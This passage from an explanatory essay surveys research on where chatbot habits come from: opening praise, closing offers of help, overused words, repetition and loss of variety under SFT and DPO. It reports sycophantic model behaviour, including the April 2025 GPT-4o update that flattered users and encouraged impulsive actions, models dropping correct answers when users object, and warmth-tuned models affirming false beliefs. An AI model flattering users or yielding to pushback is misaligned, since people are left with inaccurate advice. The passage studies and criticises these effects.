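A direct test would train copies of one model with DPO on the same prompts. The copies would differ in whether the dispreferred answers came from the model itself or from another source, and in whether those answers included loops. Counting loops at several temperatures before and after training would show how much the squeezing effect contributes.

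## Why do answers open with praise and end with offers of more help?

Researchers have studied opening praise much more closely than closing offers of help. The evidence on praise and agreement includes analyses of raters' choices, experiments on reward models and a well-documented failure in a commercial product, while the evidence on closing offers is little more than one correlation.

### What raters favored in 2023

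Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early analysis of which traits lead raters to prefer an answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 traits, such as politeness, truthfulness and concision. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

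With everything else equal, an answer's chance of winning changed by at most about 6 percentage points when it had a trait the other answer lacked. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 points, slightly more than for the 55% preference that became a near-universal habit in the earlier example. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped. But none of the 23 traits was a compliment or a closing offer, and the closest were politeness, friendliness and empathy.

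Sharma and colleagues also measured several kinds of sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The model's comments on an argument depended increasingly on whether the user claimed to like it, which is the kind of sycophancy closest to flattery. The model also became more likely to repeat users' errors about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made those repeated errors less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

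The same reward model often penalized blunt corrections. The researchers used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers had an advantage because each was the one that a related reward model rated best out of 4,096. Still, a reply such as "No, it's Canberra" may score badly partly because it is curt.

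### Enthusiasm in user votes

More recent votes show little sign that users reward compliments. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label 40 traits in 10,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They measured how strongly each trait went with winning:

$$\text{strength} = \text{relevance} \times (2p - 1)$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait, and $p$ is the share of those pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won. Strength is therefore roughly the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost.

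The traits most strongly associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Compliments and politeness were in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so their strengths must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics and values, however, raters favored more polite and less casual answers.

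An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick competed for these votes on Chatbot Arena in spring 2025, while Meta released a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. The Arena version scored 0.95 for enthusiasm, meaning it was the more enthusiastic one in nearly every pair, and also 0.95 for actively engaging with the user. Meta may have tuned it to win votes, but a comparison of outputs can't show how it was trained.

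### The same answer with and without flattery

Natural pairs of answers differ in many ways at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made artificial pairs to isolate the effects of length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each trait, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing either one with the original would also have measured the side effects of rewriting.

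For sycophancy, the paper used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o had to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language without exaggerating. One example opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

Four open reward models and three language models acting as judges then chose between the versions. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required technical knowledge.

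People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but the language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such a judge could add a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

The reward models differed more from people on length and jargon. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Both the reward models and people chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

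Reward models and people can have similar overall rates and still disagree about individual pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. If people chose the flattering version half the time and a reward model's choices were unrelated to theirs, the two would disagree in 50% of pairs.

However, the raters hardly agreed with one another either. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three raters chose the same answer and 2/3 when one dissented. Raters who chose by coin toss would average 0.75, and the actual raters averaged 0.74 on sycophancy. Much of the disagreement between reward models and people may therefore be noise in the raters' choices. Mild flattery seems either to please some people and put off others or to make little difference.

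For some traits, the reward models exaggerated patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, and a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. Across the artificial pairs for all five traits, the average correlation between a trait and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

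### A correction that didn't help with flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct these preferences with additional training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted trait, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Trait | Choices of the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
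|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change well within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did.

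The design of the new pairs may also have limited the effect. Each pair compares an answer that had already won with a flattering version of one that had already lost. A reward model can often rank these correctly by quality alone, in which case the pair has little influence on training. If each pair had instead compared an answer with a flattering copy of itself, flattery would have been the only difference to learn from. The researchers also used only 500 new pairs for sycophancy, compared with 750 to 1,000 for each of the other traits. They didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards.

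### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery involved rewards based on user feedback. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

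OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's May 2 follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

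Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Stored memories about a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose that the main reward is 0.15 points lower for a flattering answer and that each of two new signals adds 0.1. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.05 points with either signal alone but raises it by 0.05 with both. If 30% of the reference model's answers flatter the user and β is 0.05, the ideal model's share falls to 14% with either signal alone but rises to 54% with both.

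OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

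Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and give users more control over the model's personality.

This explanation is credible, but OpenAI describes it as an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removes one signal at a time. We therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

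Cheng and colleagues' experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026 and described by Wu and colleagues, suggest why users might reward such behavior. Participants preferred assistants that validated their side of a conflict and trusted them more, even though the advice made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Users who rate an answer immediately can't account for its later effect on a friendship.

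### Politeness and its costs

Courtesy can be useful even when it adds no facts. Wu and colleagues point out that reassurance may suit someone who has described a personal trouble, and that a conventional phrase can help readers follow an answer. But they also cite a 2025 study in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings.

Tests of sycophancy may also penalize answers that users find merely polite. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticize the research for not testing how people perceive the answers.

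Training a model to sound warm can, however, make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

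This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the persona and measured the result. But they changed it by fine-tuning for warmth, not by ordinary preference training. The experiment also doesn't show that saying "Great question!" causes errors. A model may learn to be agreeable as it learns to sound kind, and a different training method might separate the two.

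### Do current models flatter less?

Compliments have become less common in some model families. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Chatbot Arena prompts to ten models and compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's. Two annotator models labeled the answers, because a single annotator might be biased toward its own family. In the table, a positive number means the model complimented the user's question more than GPT-4o did.

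| Model | Labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.55 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5 Chat | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users much more than GPT-4o did, but its successors were close to GPT-4o's level. GPT-5 Chat's successors also gave fewer compliments than it did. Training a chat model therefore doesn't have to produce frequent praise. Because the scores are relative to GPT-4o, a score near zero doesn't show how often a model praises users.

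A model that compliments users less may still falsely agree with them just as often. Yao and colleagues found that most models released after full training give in when a user objects and names a different answer. These models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5.5 combines both faults in one score. The average of 1.60 is slightly below its predecessor's and close to the bottom of a scale that starts at 1. But the same average could come from slight flattery in most conversations or serious flattery in a few. For example, the average would be 1.60 if 85% of conversations scored 1 and the other 15% scored 5.

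Model rankings also depend on the test. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ten models in medical conversations where the user pushed back with increasing force. The study ranked models differently from SycEval, which also measures how models respond to objections.

### What is known about closing offers

Findeis and colleagues also provide the most direct measurement for closings. In the Chatbot Arena votes, ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03 (95% interval −0.04 to −0.02), meaning that answers that ended this way lost slightly more often than they won.

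The number could reflect a strong dislike in a few pairs or a weak one in many. If the two answers differed on this trait in 10% of pairs, the answer with the question won 35% of those pairs. If they differed in half of all pairs, it won 47% of those.

Follow-up questions only partly overlap with offers of help. The category includes "Would you like a version for beginners?" but not "Let me know if you need anything else." It also includes requests for clarification, which a model may make instead of answering. Voters penalized refusals and evasive answers too, so when a model asked for clarification, they may have disliked the missing answer more than the question.

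Findeis and colleagues didn't compare the same answer with and without a closing offer, as a controlled study would. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues included closings among the traits they studied. Real raters might therefore be indifferent to such offers or even dislike them, unlike the hypothetical raters in the earlier example.

### Could training reinforce endings that nobody judges?

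Closing offers could spread even if raters ignore them. Preference training changes the probability of the whole answer, so a closing offer in a winning answer can become more likely even if the opening lines decided the comparison. This explanation is an inference, but experiments in *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) support the idea that opening lines can decide the comparison.

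They kept only the beginning of both answers in each preference pair. They then trained reward models on three datasets and used DPO on one of them, Skywork. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, which was 21.5% before training.

| Share of each answer kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | Win rate after DPO |
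|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

Removing the second half of every answer did little harm overall, but the effect differed by task. With half of each Skywork answer removed, accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 73% on ordinary chat, where closing offers fit best. The later parts of chat answers must therefore have contained something useful to the reward model.

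The second step of the explanation is weaker, because a trait that nobody judges doesn't automatically become more common. If closing offers are unrelated to which answer wins, they appear as often in losing answers as in winning ones, so training raises and lowers their probability equally on average. Offers spread only if they accompany something that raters reward.

Preference training could easily make closing offers more common even if raters don't favor them. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset mostly come from a stronger model, which ends 60% of its answers with an offer, while the weaker model does so 40% of the time. In 100 pairs, training would push offers up about 60 times and down about 40 times, even if the raters had read only the first sentence of each answer. Answers cut off at the length limit could have a similar effect, because they tend to lose and have no closing.

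Qi and colleagues' shortened data could help test this idea, though the researchers didn't count closing offers. A model trained with DPO on answers truncated to half their length shouldn't learn these offers directly from the pairs, because the endings are missing. If it made as many offers as a model trained on complete answers, that would be evidence against the idea.

In a token-by-token comparison, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B differed most from its SFT version at the start of an answer, and the difference shrank as the answer went on. This helps explain why openings are so prone to stock phrases, because even a slight preference for praise would act where training changes the model most.

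The same result is evidence, though not decisive, against strong reinforcement of closings. Qi and colleagues averaged over answers by position, counting from the start. Because answers vary in length, this would blur a change confined to the last sentence. Also, once an answer reaches "Let me know if", both versions of the model would probably finish the offer in much the same way, so a large increase in offers could add little to the measured difference.

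## Do these habits come from preference training or from earlier data?

OpenAI traced one habit to a specific reward, and the case shows why the effects of preference training and earlier data are hard to separate. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed.

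### A reward for playful answers

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one labeled "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. The personality's instructions, which asked for a playful and wise mentor, explain part of the difference.

OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or whether the reward responded to the words themselves. Playful answers may have scored well and also happened to contain more goblins. The habit would grow in either case, because a trait spreads if it goes with high reward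 among the model's own answers.

This case is direct evidence about optimizing a reward, but OpenAI doesn't say whether human comparisons shaped that reward, so it is only indirect evidence about training on preference pairs.

### From one personality to the next model

The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. This would happen if training raised these words' logits by a similar amount after every prompt. For example, if the odds grew fivefold everywhere, a word in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers would rise to about 5% and 0.05%. OpenAI did not test this explanation, but different prompts share the same weights, so some spread to other prompts is expected.

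The habit also spread through SFT data. Developers reuse one model's outputs as SFT examples for the next, which then learns the quirk by imitation and writes more examples of it. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

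The KL penalty can't stop such a loop, because each new reference model has already learned the habit. For example, if each generation's reward triples the odds of a word and the next model imitates the result perfectly, a word that started in 1 of 10,000 answers would be in about 27 of 10,000 after three generations. This could happen even if no single round moved the model far from its reference.

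OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to the coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions.

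OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the decisive test. Still, the explanation is convincing, and it means both answers are probably right for GPT-5.5. The habit began with a reward, and the model may have learned much of it from SFT data.

### One model before and after DPO

Open models allow cleaner comparisons when developers publish a copy after each training stage. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* discusses a pair of answers from Tülu 3 70B, one written after SFT and the other after DPO. The DPO answer is longer and more heavily formatted, but both answers define RLHF, contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, go through the challenges and end on a hopeful note about current research. The stock outline and upbeat ending were therefore already there after SFT. One answer from each stage isn't enough to show how general this is.

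Lambert also describes Starling Beta, a chat model from March 2024. Its developers started from another organization's finished chat model and added only a reward model and PPO. Its answers became longer on average, and the model rose ten places on Chatbot Arena. Since the starting model had already been trained for chat, the extra length must have come from the preference stage.

Neither SFT nor DPO automatically produces every tic. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts a stock Mandarin construction in 12 open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints come from five model families, all with a base and an SFT version and two with a DPO version as well. Ten of the twelve used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text and 2.4 to 8.7 in commercial models. The open models' training recipes did not reproduce the commercial models'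 heavy use of the construction. That heavy use could come from the commercial developers' data, their rewards or the size of their models, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

### Where "nuanced" and "underscore" come from

The best-known overused words, such as "delve" and "intricate", are from academic prose. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback causes this overuse. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020.

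"Underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the tuned model's, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The largest percentage increases are unreliable, because 0.6 per million corresponds to about one occurrence in the whole sample. "Radar" rose by 2,591% because several of the abstracts were about radar. But the general pattern is reliable. Of 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

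This comparison shows that the words appear after pretraining, but it doesn't identify the stage, because the tuned Llama had been through SFT, DPO and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause, so they tested whether raters like the words.

The researchers had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained the best-known suspect words, such as "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the remaining suspect words and the other had few. The raters came from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters. In 4,039 usable ratings, they preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

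Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, also gives 52.4%, but its published significance is for a comparison with zero, not with 50%. The result is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

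If the preference is real, it is worth about 0.1 points of reward. Under the ideal solution, an 84-fold increase like that of "nuanced" would then require a β of about 0.02. A β that low means strong optimization, though repeated rounds of training could have a similar effect.

The results for "nuanced" count against this explanation. In pairs where the version with more suspect words contained "nuanced", that version won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. So raters tended to reject texts containing the word with the largest increase. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had begun to stand out. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words. People who rated answers before these words became notorious may have judged them more favorably. If so, the explanation could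 still hold, but this would be hard to test with a new experiment.

### A study that finds no effect of tuning

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes the opposite, that the familiar AI style does not come from instruction tuning or RLHF. The study covers 13 existing models and four small ones trained for the study. Each wrote 1,000 essays on topics such as remote work and climate change. Mahapatra counted how often 24 features appeared, including headers, lists, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion", and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the human text does.

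The conclusion rests on four pairs of base and tuned models.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. In three of the four pairs the average more than doubled, and in one it grew 13-fold. Even that increase isn't significant, because the 24 ratios vary so much that the test has little power and one feature can dominate an average. Headers account for more than four fifths of the tuned OLMo's figure, because the human text used for comparison contained almost none. The phrase "delve into" accounts for about 60% of the figure for the base Llama 3.1, which belongs to the only pair in which the average fell.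 The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The paper's claims are hard to reconcile. Its abstract attributes the extreme style to instruction-tuned systems, but the averages it quotes for them include five base models. It places the origin of the style "later in the pipeline" in one passage and before alignment in another. Tuning is the obvious explanation if tuned systems have a distinctive style that base models lack, but otherwise the claim about tuned systems is wrong.

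Mahapatra settles on an explanation that involves neither training stage. People mostly ask chat models to explain things, and explanatory prose has more lists and headings than an average web page. A list also tends to continue once it has begun. Both points are reasonable, but the first raises a problem for the measurements. The study compared model-written essays with a mixture of all kinds of text, so some of the excess it measured comes from the essay form. Human essays on the same topics would have been a better baseline.

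The study also misses most of the habits discussed here. No model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely" in response to these essay prompts, and the 24 features don't include praise for the user or offers of more help. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether preference training causes flattery or stock closings.

One result does point to earlier data. A base model, Llama 3.1 8B, has the highest ratio for "delve into", about 178. Its pretraining text is more recent than the human text used as the baseline, and may include pages written with ChatGPT. If so, the model could have picked up the phrase from older chat models, much as GPT-5.5 picked up goblins, but nobody has checked whether it did.

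Mahapatra also tried to correct the style during pretraining, by rewarding a small model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. The recommended setting brought the average ratio to 0.78, closer to 1 than that of any commercial model tested. But it also made the model much worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 48 to 787. A much weaker setting reached an average of 0.96 with a perplexity of 54, which undermines the paper's claim that only strong intervention works. Large errors in opposite directions can also average out to nearly 1.

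### Training for and against repetition

Experiments that change only the training method avoid many of these problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B both to repeat itself and to stop doing so. They started with about 756,000 repetitive answers. They cut each one off after the first copy of the repeated passage and had a larger Llama model continue from there without repeating. This produced pairs of answers that are identical until the loop begins.

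One group of models learned through SFT to imitate either the repetitive answers or the repaired ones. A second group learned through DPO to prefer one kind of answer to the other. A third group had SFT and then DPO with the same aim.

| Training | Aim | Internal rotation | Probability of repetitive answers | Perplexity of repaired answers | Repeated character runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More repetition | 27.8° | 0.97 | 3.70 | 72% |
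| SFT | Less repetition | 25.8° | 0.92 | 3.52 | 37% |
| DPO | More repetition | 3.6° | 0.92 | 2.95 | 40% |
| DPO | Less repetition | 7.2° | 0.88 | 2.91 | 43% |
| SFT, then DPO | More repetition | 36.1° | 0.97 | 5.00 | 94% |
| SFT, then DPO | Less repetition | 35.2° | 0.60 | 3.87 | 56% |

The last column gives the share of three-character runs in the model's output that repeat earlier ones. SFT controlled this share well, with a difference of 35 points between the model trained for repetition and the one trained against it. DPO on its own hardly changed it, and the model trained against repetition repeated slightly more than the one trained for it.

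Most surprisingly, adding DPO against repetition (last row) increased repetition in the model's own output from 37% to 56%, even though it cut the probability of repetitive answers from 0.92 to 0.60, as intended. The repaired answers also became less probable, with perplexity rising from 3.52 to 3.87. This looks like likelihood displacement. Both kinds of answer in the training pairs lost probability, and some of that probability may have gone to other repetitive text.

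This measure is crude, however. Ordinary English often repeats short runs of letters such as "the" and "ing", and the share rises as a text gets longer, so DPO may have raised it simply by making the answers longer. Wang and colleagues also did not check that the repaired answers were free of repetition. Liquid AI, which also used looping answers as the dispreferred ones, counted actual loops and found far fewer after DPO, so the outcome in the table is not inevitable.

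The experiment was mainly meant to show how training changes the network internally. Wang and colleagues selected a few dozen internal units whose activity predicts repetition, found the main directions in which that activity varies, and measured how far training rotated them. SFT rotated them by about 27° on average and DPO by about 5°. In a parallel experiment on sycophancy, the rotations were about 23° for SFT and 10° for DPO. The researchers conclude that SFT rewrites the structures behind a habit, while DPO mostly changes how much the model uses them.

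If this is right, preference training would tend to strengthen habits that earlier stages created. But DPO also changed the models' behavior much less than SFT did, so the small rotations might mean only that DPO had less effect in these runs. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SFT and DPO models whose behavior had changed by the same amount.

Comparisons of released models support the view that repetition comes from before tuning. Wang and colleagues list a baseline tendency to repeat for six pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned version had the lower value in every pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value fell from 0.91 to 0.76. These comparisons can't show which training stage caused the drop.

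### Which stage reduces variety?

Researchers have long associated preference training with less variety in a model's writing, which can show up as repeated phrases. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than models trained with SFT, but gave less varied answers.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended the comparison to more methods. They applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same SFT version of the 2023 model LLaMA 7B, and also tested best-of-16. KTO learns from answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO combines a preference loss with continued SFT. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed.

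The methods differed little on an average of three measures of variety. On the one that compares the meanings of answers, every method except ORPO produced less variety than SFT alone. ORPO may be the exception because it includes an SFT component. The loss of variety is modest and depends on the measure. Some of it may come from learning to give similar refusals, since preference training also used safety data that the SFT model had never seen.

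The same experiments show how much length depends on the data. An earlier PPO model, trained on the same general instruction data without safety pairs, was clearly more verbose. When Janiak and colleagues added safety pairs to the preference data, their PPO model gave more concise answers than the SFT model. DPO and KTO models trained on the same mixture were often less concise. An AI judge made these assessments and agreed with people on conciseness only 63% of the time.

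Variety can also disappear across models, so that different companies' models give the same answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words in 96 categories, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were less varied than people's.

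Parikh also tested open models from three training pipelines after each stage. SFT moved their answers closer to those of other models than any other stage did, and later stages changed little. Parikh cites other researchers who disagree about the timing. Fortier and colleagues found that the convergence was present after SFT in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, while Liu attributes the loss of variety within a model to preference optimization.

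These findings are compatible because agreeing with other models is different from repeating oneself. SFT could determine which answer a model favors, and later stages could make the model choose it more consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides some support for this. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

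Recent models differ widely in how much variety they lose. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the results of asking each model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of cases. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. Comparisons with base models suggest that tuning causes this loss of variety, but they don't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

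### Is a taste for familiar text to blame?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters seem to favor text to which a base model already assigns high probability. Preference training on their ratings would then shift more probability to that text and make the model's answers less varied.

Raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities in Tülu 3 also sharpened during SFT, which uses no comparisons, and during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where those tastes play no direct part. Raters could still have influenced SFT indirectly if the example answers came from a model that had already been through preference training.

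Juzek and Ward's experiment is compatible with raters preferring familiar text, even though any preference it found was for words that the base model rarely used. A text can contain a few unusual words and still be probable as a whole, so raters may like conventional prose that occasionally uses a word like "underscore".

Sharpening also can't change which answer comes first, because it preserves the order of the probabilities. If base models ranked words by how common they are, sharpening could not make "serendipity" the top answer, since it is 113th in frequency among the 122 words that Parikh's models chose. The favorite answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories.

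However, a base model's ranking of words after a specific request can be very different from their general frequency. People who are asked for an interesting word may well write "serendipity", and the training text may reflect that. Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT reveals and amplifies a convergence that already exists in the base model. If so, the favorite answer would come from pretraining, and raters' taste for familiar text would only make it harder to avoid.
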